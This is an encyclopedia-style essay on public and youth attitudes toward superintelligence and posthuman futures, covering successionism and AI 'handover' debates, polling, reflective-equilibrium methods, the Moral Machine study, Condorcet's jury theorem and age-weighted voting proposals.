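# Public and youth views on superintelligence and posthuman futures, and their use in ethics and education

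## What superintelligence and posthuman futures are, and why people are asked about them

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. A posthuman future is one in which technology has radically altered human beings, or in which other kinds of minds have taken their place. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about both for decades. More recently, pollsters, psychologists and teachers have begun to ask the public, including children and teenagers, about them, and campaigners have begun to use the answers.

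Questions about superintelligence have become less remote. By September 2026, Claude, the AI company Anthropic's model, was writing over 90% of the company's code, according to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). In October, AI systems found critical security flaws in core internet infrastructure, according to *The Silent Consensus* (2026) by Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at Anthropic's rival OpenAI. A month later, after Anthropic made a breakthrough on a "Holy Grail" problem in mathematics, many people in the industry thought superintelligence was imminent, according to *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026).

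### Superintelligence and human-level AI

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass people in every intellectual activity, and argued that it would be the last invention they ever needed to make. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) traces the idea from Good to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave it its present name. Bostrom's definition covers any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. It leaves open how the intellect works and, as the passage quoted in *AI as IA* (2025) shows, whether it has any conscious experience. Whether it does matters a great deal if someone proposes that a superintelligence should replace humanity.

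The definition of superintelligence includes breadth of ability. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and AlphaZero, which mastered Go, chess and shogi, were better than any human at their games but could do nothing else. Bostrom calls such systems domain-specific superintelligences.

Superintelligence also implies a level of ability. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and "artificial superintelligence" for one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. AI at the level of a human expert falls between the two. It could do the work of a good lawyer or chemist, while a superintelligence would outperform a whole institute of chemists working together. Many writers use the terms interchangeably, so survey respondents can hardly be expected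 to distinguish them. Someone who says that superintelligence would be useful may be picturing an AI that is only about as capable as a human colleague.

### Enhanced humans, uploaded minds and AI successors

Human enhancement means using technology to raise human abilities above the normal range, rather than to treat illness. Taken far enough, it would produce people who had bodies and human ancestors but were otherwise not much like anyone now alive. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) quotes at length from a *New York Times* interview in which the investor Peter Thiel described such a future. Thiel wants people to become immortal and to be able to remake their hearts, minds and bodies with technology. When asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure, he hesitated long enough for the interviewer to remark on it, then said yes.

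Mind uploading is the hypothetical transfer or copying of a person's mind to a computer. Torres reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed up with the startup Nectome to have his brain preserved at death for this purpose. Whether uploading would save anyone depends on whether it transfers the mind or copies it. Torres argues that only copying makes sense, because a program can have duplicates. One duplicate of you could die while another lived, and a single person cannot be both alive and dead. On this view, uploading is what the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci calls an expensive form of suicide.

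The argument works well against the claim that two copies are both you, but it is less clear that it applies to an upload that nobody duplicates. Someone who thinks that we are our memories and our ability to reflect on them can reply to it, and Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, count that theory of identity among the most widely accepted. So two people can both reject uploading in a survey, one because life in a computer sounds dreadful and the other because they believe there would be no life in it at all.

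AI successors would be nonhuman minds in their own right. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes Elon Musk as saying that superintelligence reaching the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". He was comparing humanity to a bootloader, the small program that starts up a computer and then gives way to the main system.

### The dispute over AI successors

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, hosted a symposium on the idea in a San Francisco mansion in June 2025. He uses the term "worthy successor" for a posthuman intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, control the government and decide the future path of life. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in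 cosmic evolution. In these statements, Faggella and Page declare their views more than they argue for them.

The philosopher Derek Shiller, whom Torres also quotes, does give an argument for replacing human beings with artificial creatures. He reasons that resources are finite, and that at some point the resources that keep human beings alive could instead sustain artificial creatures with better lives. A beneficent person should then choose that our children be artificial, and humanity should "engineer our extinction" to make room for them. The argument works only if artificial creatures have lives that can go well or badly, which Bostrom's definition leaves open. Beneficence must also be a matter of how much good there is in the world, no matter who enjoys it. Someone who thinks we owe something in particular to the people who already exist, and to the children they hope to have, can accept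 Shiller's calculation and still refuse to act on it.

Lavazza and Vilaça defend AI heirs from nearly the opposite starting point. They hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them. They borrow the philosopher Guy Kahane's idea that, if there is no other life in the universe, the end of life on Earth might be the end of all value. In their view, heirs are an option only if extinction is approaching anyway, and slowly enough to leave time to prepare, as with irreversible climate change or a series of incurable viruses. People could then build humanoid robots that watch particular individuals and learn to reproduce their voices, memories, tastes and attachments. The model comes from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother arranges for a robot companion to take the place of her gravely ill daughter.

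Such robots would probably not be conscious as humans are. Lavazza and Vilaça accept this and claim only that part of the world's value would survive, since the robots could treat one another well and might even restart biological life. This claim is somewhat at odds with their view that extinction is so bad because it removes sentient beings, since the heirs they consider realistic are not fully sentient. They concede that Kahane and Peter Singer would probably grant these heirs only instrumental value.

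Nobody could copy billions of people, so someone would also have to decide whom to copy and, for example, whether to include only the young or leave out criminals. Lavazza and Vilaça expect disagreements that no democratic procedure could settle in time, and they propose letting a machine-learning algorithm choose. But somebody would have to tell the algorithm what a good selection is, which means people would still have to decide whose views should count.

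Torres calls all of these views "digital eugenics". Twentieth-century eugenicists wanted some groups of humans to dominate others, and in Torres's reading, today's technologists want a new kind of being to replace the entire species. The label fits Shiller, who compares two populations by quality of life and would end one of them. It fits Altman badly, because wanting his own brain preserved doesn't imply a plan for anyone else. Torres also includes the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky because of a heavily conditional remark that he would trade humanity for caring superintelligences if that were the only way to get them and would reliably work.

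Torres's distinction between two kinds of extinction is more useful, especially for writing or interpreting survey questions. Terminal extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* dies out, and final extinction happens if it also leaves no successors. A person who counts digital descendants as part of "humanity" can sincerely oppose human extinction and yet not mind the death of the last biological human. Most people presumably take "extinction" to mean that *Homo sapiens* dies out.

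It is hard to tell how many people in the AI industry hold successionist views. Torres thinks these views are close to the mainstream in Silicon Valley, partly because the computer scientist Jaron Lanier reports meeting many AI workers who hold them. Teslo has overheard people in San Francisco express these views but does not think they are common. These accounts are anecdotal, but Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies, who judge acts by the total welfare that results, might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs.

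Some opponents want a renewed humanism. Ball told a Harvard audience in October 2026 that people could become "not a transhuman, but a man expanded" (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He hopes people will use AI to do more themselves, though he acknowledged that he could be wrong and that companies run by AI might outcompete those run by people. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) discusses Musk's description of humanity as a bootloader for digital superintelligence alongside much smaller cases of people giving up their role to AI, such as a speaker whose slides Claude had obviously written. The humanist camp also includes organizations, with a teachers' union, an actors' union and Christian groups among the endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which is about keeping humans in charge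 of AI.

### How public opinion came into it

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the conservative commentator Steve Bannon. The statement has 71,390 signatures, according to its website.

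Under the condition about the public, the prohibition would stand if most people did not want superintelligence, even if every expert agreed that it was safe and controllable. This gives the public a veto that does not depend on knowing more about the risks than experts do. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." Whether morality requires such consent is a separate question.

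The signatories did not say how strong the public buy-in must be, which public must give it, how anyone would measure it, or whether it must include people too young to vote. The description of the AI in question also varies slightly. The statement's preamble refers to AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most", a lower threshold that developers could reach much sooner.

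The announcement also shows how a poll result can change meaning when it is restated. The institute had commissioned a poll in which 5% of Americans supported the status quo of unregulated development. Its president, Max Tegmark, restated this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", although a person can want both regulation and a race. The White House was unmoved. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* noted at the time that one senior official there had recently dismissed existential risk from AI and another had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering".

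A year later, the debate had moved from whether to build superintelligence to who would be in charge afterwards. Teslo distinguishes successionism from "handover", in which humanity survives but entrusts the direction of its future to AI. The blogger Scott Alexander has defended a version of handover. He argues that if people had satisfied themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned with their values, they might as well prompt it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Ball rejects the belief that something like this is inevitable, which he calls the "silent consensus".

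On 25 November 2026, Mills reported in Axios that a consensus had formed among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Proponents draw an analogy with self-driving cars. They argue that once statistics show the machine is safer, it is logical for people to drive less, and that it likewise becomes irrational, perhaps unethical, to keep control of anything AI does better. The analogy is weaker than it looks because everyone agrees that better driving means fewer deaths, while directing a society includes deciding what "better" means, and no comparable statistics exist for that decision.

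Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had already written that nobody should be okay with a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman had called the idea terrible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that carries out a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and accused unnamed rivals of posturing about human control while building the same products as everyone else. Axios stood by its story.

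Amodei's distinction is real and answers the car analogy, but it does not settle where a task ends and governing begins. Amodei has also said that in "life-critical" cases society will want to turn decisions over to AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writings that he supports handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's denial consistent with his public record, but argues that no AI company has a workable alternative to handover other than not building superintelligence.

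Public opinion was part of this dispute from the start. Mills reports that some AI leaders were privately annoyed by talk of handing over decisions because they feared it would feed a backlash. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, was already telling interviewers that God gave dominion over the Earth "not to robots, not to agents". *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) found that in five national polls that year, most American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Days after the Axios story, *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) presented a poll in which majorities rejected even the futures that AI developers regard as success. Teslo argues that listening to the public is a matter of fairness, because it is wrong to impose something so momentous on people who have had no say in it.

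### Ways of finding out what people think

Researchers choose a method based on what they want to learn about these views. Pollsters put fixed questions to a representative sample to learn how many people choose each answer. Experimenters give randomly assigned groups different versions of a case, such as an extinction with or without successors, to learn which details change people's judgement. Psychologists combine answers to many related items into an attitude scale to find out what sort of person favours uploading or enhancement, and what other beliefs they tend to hold. Organisers of citizens' assemblies bring together people, usually chosen by lot, to hear evidence and debate for days or weeks, then see what they recommend once they know more. Classroom researchers study what students understand about these futures, and whether teaching changes their views or only how well they explain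 them.

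## How public views can count in ethical argument

Even if a reliable poll showed that most people think it would be wrong to build superintelligence, it would not follow that building it would be wrong. The poll measures people's opinions, and a further argument is needed to get from those to a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. In 1740 David Hume remarked that moral writers move from sentences containing "is" to sentences containing "ought" without explaining the step, and philosophers call this difficulty the is–ought problem.

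Public opinion alone cannot establish that something is wrong, because the majority can be mistaken. If whatever most people think wrong were wrong, the first opponents of slavery would have been mistaken until they had persuaded more than half the population. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, point out that almost everyone once believed women were subordinate.

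Public views could count in ethical argument in four ways, even if majorities are sometimes wrong. What people want may be a guide to what is good for them. Their moral judgements may be fallible evidence of what is right. People may be entitled to a say in decisions that affect them, whether or not they judge well. And a policy that people will not tolerate may fail. Writers on technology often do not distinguish between these ideas, although the ideas support different conclusions. If people are entitled to a say, for example, it could be wrong to build superintelligence without asking them, even if building it were otherwise a good idea.

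### Interests, legitimacy and what will work

People usually know their own lives better than researchers do. If a majority dread living alongside superintelligence, that is some reason to expect their lives to go worse with it, which is a reason against building it under almost every moral theory. The respondents' views can count in this way even if they aren't good at ethics, as long as they are tolerable judges of what is good for them.

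Unfortunately, people judge badly about conditions they have never lived in. Savulescu and colleagues cite evidence that most people, doctors included, predict poorly how they would feel if they were disabled, and that disabled people report high satisfaction with their lives. Nobody has lived with a superintelligence or as an upload, so predictions about those lives are unlikely to be better. People's answers can also part company with their conduct. In surveys, fewer than 45% of pregnant women said that they would end the pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do so. (Some of the difference may reflect who takes the test, since a woman who would continue regardless has less reason to take it.)

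Posthuman futures raise a further problem because people may be judging events that happen after they die. Someone who hates the idea of AIs inheriting the Earth in 2300 can't be predicting her own welfare. Her wishes about the distant future may count among her interests, though philosophers dispute this. If they don't, she is making a moral judgement, and we should assess it as one.

According to the argument from legitimacy, if a company is about to change everyone's life, everyone has a claim to take part in the decision, whether or not they would judge well. The Future of Life Institute's demand for "strong public buy-in" makes most sense as an appeal to legitimacy. Savulescu and colleagues hold a moderate version of the argument. They think a law without majority support can still be legitimate if the public had a part in making it, for instance by electing the legislators. But they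 also think that while people are still deciding which policy to adopt, public support for one counts in its favour.

John Stuart Mill's classic objection is that a majority can be a tyrant. It may vote to impose a technology's risks on a minority, which is unfair even if the minority is consulted first. Polls have the further weakness that respondents do not take part in a decision. Referendum voters do, but Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu argue in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making* that referendums often give coarse results that miss the reasons behind people's preferences. A "no" to superintelligence might mean never, not yet, or not by these companies, and each would call for a different law.

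Public views also limit what a policy can achieve. Savulescu and colleagues describe a survey in which 76% of participants said that driverless cars should save the most lives when a crash is unavoidable. But on a scale from 1 to 100, participants rated their willingness to buy a car that would sacrifice them at 19, compared with 50 for one that would protect them and their families. They were also less likely to say they would buy a driverless car at all if the government required it to save the most lives. So if driverless cars are safer than human drivers, such a rule could lead to more deaths overall, because fewer people would switch to them.

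Under this argument, opposition matters only as an obstacle, so a well-founded moral objection and a prejudice count equally if people hold them equally firmly. Savulescu and colleagues give such opposition little weight, and say that governments can offer reluctant buyers incentives or even coerce them. The argument is also weaker for superintelligence than for cars. A carmaker needs millions of willing customers, whereas a few well-funded companies could build a superintelligence that most people did not want, unless voters made their governments step in.

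### Moral judgements as evidence

Philosophers rely on judgements about cases. They reject a theory that permits torturing an innocent person for fun, and they don't need a better theory to know that this is wrong. If the judgements of a few hundred philosophers can count against a theory, it is hard to see why everyone else's should carry no weight. Savulescu and colleagues warn that ignoring the public would replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". They add that philosophers, like other people, are prone to framing effects, in which the wording or introduction of a question changes people's answers.

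In 1951 John Rawls proposed that ethical argument should start only from what he called considered judgements. People make these when they are impartial, know the relevant facts, understand the interests at stake with sympathy and try seriously to overcome their own prejudices. A gut reaction to a survey question about mind uploading would rarely meet these conditions.

Reflective equilibrium is the method of adjusting such judgements and general principles to each other until they cohere. Someone might judge that it would be wrong to end humanity to make room for happier artificial creatures, but also accept the principle that we should bring about as much welfare as possible. The principle can require what the judgement forbids, as Shiller's argument for replacing humanity shows, so she must revise or give up one of them. She might restrict the principle to the welfare of those who exist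 or will exist anyway. She then has to check what the new principle implies elsewhere, for instance about whether it matters that there are future generations at all. She may like those implications even less, in which case she has to revise the principle or her judgements again.

The equilibrium is "wide" if it also includes background theories about the world. *Ethical analysis in HTA of complex health interventions*, a paper on health technology assessment, gives the example of cochlear implants for deaf children. Someone may judge the implants acceptable, hold the principle that a child should have an open future, and believe a theory about how hearing affects a child's cognitive and emotional development. The judgment, principle and theory support one another, although one can examine each separately.

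Peter Singer objects to reflective equilibrium because it starts from our particular moral judgements, which he suspects come from "discarded religious systems" and from customs that once helped groups to survive. If so, making these prejudices consistent with one another would not turn them into knowledge. T. M. Scanlon replies that the alternatives to reflective equilibrium are illusory. Singer also has to rely on some moral judgement, such as that everyone's interests count equally. A more practical difficulty is that people who start from different judgements may reach different equilibria, while a country can have only one policy on superintelligence.

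Savulescu and colleagues therefore propose a collective version, Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP). It begins with data on public views from large surveys and, where possible, citizens' juries. Researchers then "launder" the data by checking whether answers change with question order or irrelevant changes in wording, whether respondents understood the issue and had time to think, and whether the sample resembles the population. In smaller studies, they can also compare what people say with what they do, and correct the large survey to match.

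The judgements that survive go to a group of deliberators, who may include policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, scientists and members of the public. The deliberators set their own intuitions aside and ask how well each public judgement fits the main ethical theories and principles. Savulescu and colleagues prefer to select theories that philosophers still take seriously after decades of criticism, though selecting them by popularity would help legitimacy. A judgement that fits several theories has a strong claim to shape policy, and the deliberators should discard one that nearly all the theories reject, however popular it is. Unlike Rawls's individual thinker, the deliberators do not revise the theories. Their recommendation then goes through the ordinary democratic process.

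CREP has no set procedure for handling a popular judgement that some theories support and others reject. Savulescu concedes in a later restatement, *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* (2025), that it is not exactly clear how to decide whether the theory or the intuition should give way. This is a serious gap, since most of the hard questions about superintelligence are likely to involve such conflicts. CREP also lets deliberators resolve them by giving more weight to the theories that better capture public opinion. A popular intuition can then count twice, once directly and again by adding weight to the theories that agree with it. Even so, Singapore has a national research programme built on the method, which covers AI among other subjects, according to a job notice that Bauer (2026) posted.

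### The Moral Machine

Savulescu and colleagues test their method on the Moral Machine study, which Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Online volunteers around the world decided whom a driverless car should spare when it could not spare everyone. Their choices produced over 40 million data points. Overall, the strongest of their nine preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The weaker ones included sparing people who obey the law, people of high social status, people of healthy weight, and women.

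Awad and colleagues suggested that the three strongest preferences could serve as "building blocks" for a universal machine ethics. The bioethicist John Harris called the work "useless" and thought it outrageous that anyone might settle who lives and dies by sampling preferences. Savulescu and colleagues disagree with both. They argue that a preference's strength cannot determine whether it should count, partly because strength varies by region. In the study's Eastern cluster of countries, the preference for saving the young was weaker than that for saving the law-abiding, and in the Southern cluster the preference for saving people of high status was nearly as strong as that for saving the young. The more important reason is that some preferences should not count, however strong they are. Awad and colleagues did not ask whether people would rather save members of their own ethnic group,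 but many probably would, and no one should program a car to act on that preference.

Savulescu and colleagues then launder the data, more leniently than one might expect. The participants were self-selected, and men in their twenties and thirties were over-represented. But among the roughly 490,000 participants who gave personal details, age, sex, education, income, politics and religion each had no sizeable effect on any of the nine preferences, and none reversed one. This is good evidence that the results don't simply reflect young people voting to save the young, although older people who seek out an online game about driverless cars may not be typical of older people. Savulescu and colleagues are also reassured that written and pictorial versions of the dilemmas produced the same results. That is a narrow test of framing, because both versions made participants choose a group to save,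 and neither let them say that the car should ignore age and sex altogether.

After laundering the preferences, they compare a few of them with three theories. They also include a preference for saving non-disabled people. Awad and colleagues did not study this preference, but one of the three researchers had found it in earlier work.

| Public preference | Utilitarianism (produce the most well-being) | Contractualism (choose without knowing who you will be) | Strict Kantian view (never trade one person off against another) | Verdict |
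|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | For | For | Against | Should shape policy |
| Save the young | For | For, at least when the age gap is large | Against | Perhaps, for large age gaps only |
| Save women | Against | Against | Against | Reject |
| Save non-disabled people | Depends on how disability affects well-being | For only if the disability is very severe | Against | Needs more evidence |

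The Kantian column is close to the position of a German government ethics commission, which would strictly prohibit any distinction by age, sex or physical or mental condition in an unavoidable crash. Savulescu and colleagues set this view aside on whether to save the greater number, because only utilitarianism and contractualism agree with the public on that question. In an earlier study that they cite, 107 of 109 people chose to save five lives rather than one, and the other two tossed a coin. Their verdict is reasonable, but it depends on which theories they include. With two more Kantian theories and no utilitarian one, they would have rejected the same public preference.

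The choice of theories would matter even more for superintelligence. Suppose contractualists must decide, without knowing who they will be, whether AI may replace humanity. They will presumably refuse if they know that they will be human, but they may well agree if they might turn out to be one of the AIs. Contractualism does not settle whether the parties to the agreement could include AIs, so it cannot independently confirm the public's preference for humans.

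### When a crowd knows better than one person

Even if one person's moral judgement is weak evidence, a million judgements may be strong evidence. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785 when this is so. He assumed that a question has a right answer, that each judge has the same probability *p* of being right, and that the judges are right or wrong independently of one another. A majority of three judges is right if all three or exactly two of them are right, so the probability is *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.6, this comes to 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, which is higher than the probability for any one judge alone. A majority of five would be right with probability 0.683, and a majority of 101 with probability of about 0.98.

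But larger groups are more reliable only if *p*, each judge's probability of being right, is above one half. If *p* is 0.4, a majority of three is right with probability 0.352, and larger groups do worse still. When the statistician Francis Galton studied a 1906 contest to guess the weight of an ox, he could compare the guesses with the true weight, and the middle guess was within 0.8% of it. Nobody can check whether people tend to be right about replacing humanity, because there is no known correct answer to compare their views with. Someone who trusts the majority on this question has to assume that *p* is above one half, which is most of what was in dispute.

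The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* also stresses that the question must have an answer that does not depend on the vote. The theorem can still apply if moral truths are in some way a human construction, so long as they were constructed before the vote. A bigger problem in practice is that survey questions may be ambiguous. If half the respondents to "Should companies build superintelligence?" answer according to what would be best for themselves and the other half according to what would be morally right, the majority response is not an estimate of the answer to either question.

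Independence is the other weak point. Secret voting does not secure it, because people who never speak to each other may have seen the same films and read the same news stories, and whatever misleads one of them will probably mislead others. A formula from survey statistics gives a rough estimate of the effect. When every pair of answers has correlation *r*, *n* answers carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With 2,000 people and a correlation of only 0.05, the effective sample size is 2,000/(1 + 1,999 × 0.05), or just under 20. Asking two million people would barely raise it, since it can never exceed 1/*r*, which here is 20. If each person is right with probability 0.6, a majority of about 20 independent judges is right about 82% of the time, while a majority of 2,000 would almost always be right.

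A random sample of 2,000 people still measures what the population thinks to within about two percentage points. But the population's view may be little better as evidence about ethics than the views of 20 independent people.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a more realistic version of Condorcet's theorem. They assume that the circumstances people share, such as the available evidence, sometimes mislead them but more often help them. Larger crowds are then still more reliable than smaller ones, but they remain fallible. If the shared circumstances mislead people on three questions in ten and help them on the other seven, even an enormous crowd will be right only about seven times in ten. It is hard to say whether shared circumstances help or mislead people about superintelligence, because so much of what most people know about it comes from fiction and from companies that want to build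 it.

### Whose views, measured and combined how

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, examines proposals that an AI should take its ethics from the public and argues that society has no single view to consult. The most ambitious proposal is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" of 2004, under which a superintelligence would work out what people would want if they were as intelligent as it is, and act on that. Baum objects that the designers would first have to decide whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). They cannot leave these decisions to the AI, because it needs the answers before it can begin. Democracies have had the same problem in deciding who can vote. For example, American women first got the vote because men, who already had it, voted to give it to them.

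Baum also sees a conflict between two common reasons for consulting the public. One is that people deserve a say, and the other is that crowds are wise. Calling a crowd wise implies that its decisions are better by some standard, and it would be circular to use the crowd's own opinion as that standard. So anyone who appeals to the wisdom of crowds already holds an ethical view, whereas the point of giving people a say was to avoid imposing one.

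Deciding who has standing, meaning whose views should count, is harder than it looks. The hard cases include murderers, animals, and AIs that someone can copy a billion times. Children are also a hard case. About a quarter of living people are under 15, and Baum thinks leaving them out may do little harm so long as their parents count, because parents invest heavily in their children's success. This is plausible for children's interests but less so for their opinions, because Baum himself notes that young people's views on some moral questions differ from their elders'.

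How views are measured can change the result as much as whose views are counted. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people value future gains and losses compared with present ones. The discount rates ranged from −6%, at which the future matters slightly more than the present, to infinity, at which it doesn't matter at all. Much of this spread seems to come from how researchers asked the question. Researchers could instead try to measure what people would think after ideal reflection, but Baum doubts that reflection always improves a view. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned that having children is wrong and humanity should die out.

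The remaining choice is how to combine the views, and combining them can produce a result that no one could coherently hold. Suppose a society has three age groups of equal size, and each ranks three policies on superintelligence.

| Age group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | Stop | Slow | Proceed |
| Middle-aged | Slow | Proceed | Stop |
| Old | Proceed | Stop | Slow |

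The young and the old prefer stopping to slowing, so "stop" beats "slow" by two to one. The young and the middle-aged prefer slowing to proceeding, so "slow" beats "proceed". But the middle-aged and the old prefer proceeding to stopping, so "proceed" beats "stop", and the majority preferences form a cycle. Condorcet also discovered this paradox. Three pollsters who each asked about a different pair of policies could all report a two-thirds majority, and no policy would satisfy all three majorities. If a parliament voted on the policies in pairs, whoever set the order could pick the winner. For example, a chair who wanted "slow" to win would put "stop" against "proceed" first, and then the winner, "proceed", against "slow".

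The cycle arises because the old rank slowing, the compromise, last. They might think that slowing lets less careful countries get ahead, so it is better either to stop everyone or to hurry. If they ranked slowing second instead, "slow" would beat "stop" with the votes of the middle-aged and the old, and beat "proceed" with the votes of the young and the middle-aged. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if the options lie along a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their own favourite, majority voting cannot cycle and the middle voter's favourite wins. A pollster who asks only for first choices can't tell whether this condition holds.

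Baum considers letting strong preferences outweigh weak ones, which would also break the cycle. But someone would then have to compare how strongly different people feel, and some people hold values that they refuse to trade for anything. One person might think that humanity must never give way to machines, while another thinks that nobody may ever suppress a new form of mind. Both would claim infinite weight for their views.

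Anyone who wants a particular result could also exploit any of the three choices. In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) considers how people might bias an AI by changing the society from which it takes its values. The possible means include fertility policy and even genocide. The same worry applies, in a much milder form, to teachers who influence what children think about superintelligence.

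### Whether the young should count for more

A 20-year-old will probably live with the results of a decision about superintelligence for longer than a 70-year-old. In 1970 Douglas Stewart, a visiting professor in San Diego, argued on similar grounds that Americans should lose the vote at retirement or at 70, whichever came first. In *The Disfranchisement of the Elderly, and Other Attempts to Secure Intergenerational Justice*, Van Parijs (1998) considers the proposal more calmly. He assumes that each generation should leave the next no worse off, and he doubts that ageing electorates will ensure this. In Belgium the median elector was about 41 in 1980, and demographers expected the figure to reach 56 by 2050. He therefore looks for voting rules under which even selfish people would produce a just result.

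Voting rules could take age into account in many ways. A country could lower the voting age, or let people vote only at certain ages, as in Friedrich Hayek's proposal for an assembly elected only by 40-year-olds. It could fine only young people for failing to vote. For laws with long-term effects, it could require a majority among younger voters as well as a majority overall. Parents could vote on behalf of their children, an idea the French parliament nearly adopted in the 1920s.

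The proposal closest to the argument about superintelligence would give people votes based on their remaining life expectancy. Everyone would have one vote, plus another for each 25 years they could still expect to live. Based on American figures for 1994, a person would have three votes at 18, two from about 27 and one from about 55.

Under this scheme, if the young are 20 with 60 years left, the middle-aged are 45 with 35, and the old are 70 with 15, the three groups' votes have weights of 3, 2 and 1. "Stop" then beats "slow" by four to two and "slow" beats "proceed" by five to one, but "stop" and "proceed" tie at three each. If we weight votes by single years instead, the young have 60 of the 110 votes and outvote the other two groups combined, so "stop" wins outright. Van Parijs remarks that it makes a big difference whether one counts remaining life in months or half-centuries. In this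 example, the choice of unit determines whether two-thirds of the population have any influence.

Life expectancy also depends on more than age. In the 1994 figures, white American men could expect to live another 50 years at age 24, but Black men reached that point at 16, before they could vote, so they would never have had three votes. Van Parijs finds this unacceptable and suggests that votes should decline with age at the same pace for everyone. With that change, people who die early get a larger share of votes relative to the long-lived than they do under equal voting. Under equal voting, someone who dies at 50 has the vote for 32 years and someone who dies at 90 has it for 72, so the first gets 44% of the second's lifetime votes. With three votes until 27, two until 55 and one thereafter, the proportion rises to 62%. This fits Valente's (2023) view that the best time to do justice to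 people who die early is while they are young.

Many people will object that unequal votes insult those who get fewer, whatever the consequences. One reply, from an article in the Canadian magazine Policy Options, is that the old are not a separate group in the way that women or ethnic minorities are. Everyone who lives long enough becomes old, so a rule that treats ages differently still treats people equally over their whole lives. This reply has some force for ordinary elections, but very little if a society decides only once whether to build superintelligence, because someone who is 70 at the time would never have had a young person's larger vote on it.

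Another objection is that young people, and above all children, lack the maturity to judge. Advocates of votes at 16 or 14 answer that if dependence and a poor grasp of the issues disqualified people, the electorate would be much smaller. How much immaturity matters depends on why we want the young person's view. Immaturity is a good reason to give a ten-year-old's opinion less weight as evidence of what is right, but not to give her interests less weight. It weakens her claim to a say somewhat, however the law treats that claim.

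The young may not care most about the long term. In a Swiss referendum on abandoning nuclear power in 1990, support was 64% among voters under 30, 32% among those in their fifties and 46% among those over 60. Van Parijs thinks that the very old may be more impartial about the distant future, since they have little to gain from the present way of life. With superintelligence, the young may not have more years at stake either. Some of its advocates hope that it will cure ageing. If they are right, a 70-year-old has as many years at stake as anyone, and more reason to hurry than a 20-year-old, who has more time to wait. We cannot say how many years each person stands to gain or lose without knowing how the technology will turn out.

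Van Parijs concludes that disfranchising the elderly is "definitely a bad idea", because shifting power to the young could easily leave the old with less than justice requires, and constitutions are slow to change back. He is more confident about giving younger people the vote.

### People not yet born

If the young should count for more because they have longer to live with the result, the same reasoning applies to people who are not born yet. They will live with the result for their whole lives and, if humanity survives, will vastly outnumber the living. Baum notes that the Earth should stay habitable for another few billion years. Compared with all the years that future people could live, the 60 years a 20-year-old has left and the 15 a 70-year-old has left are almost equally negligible.

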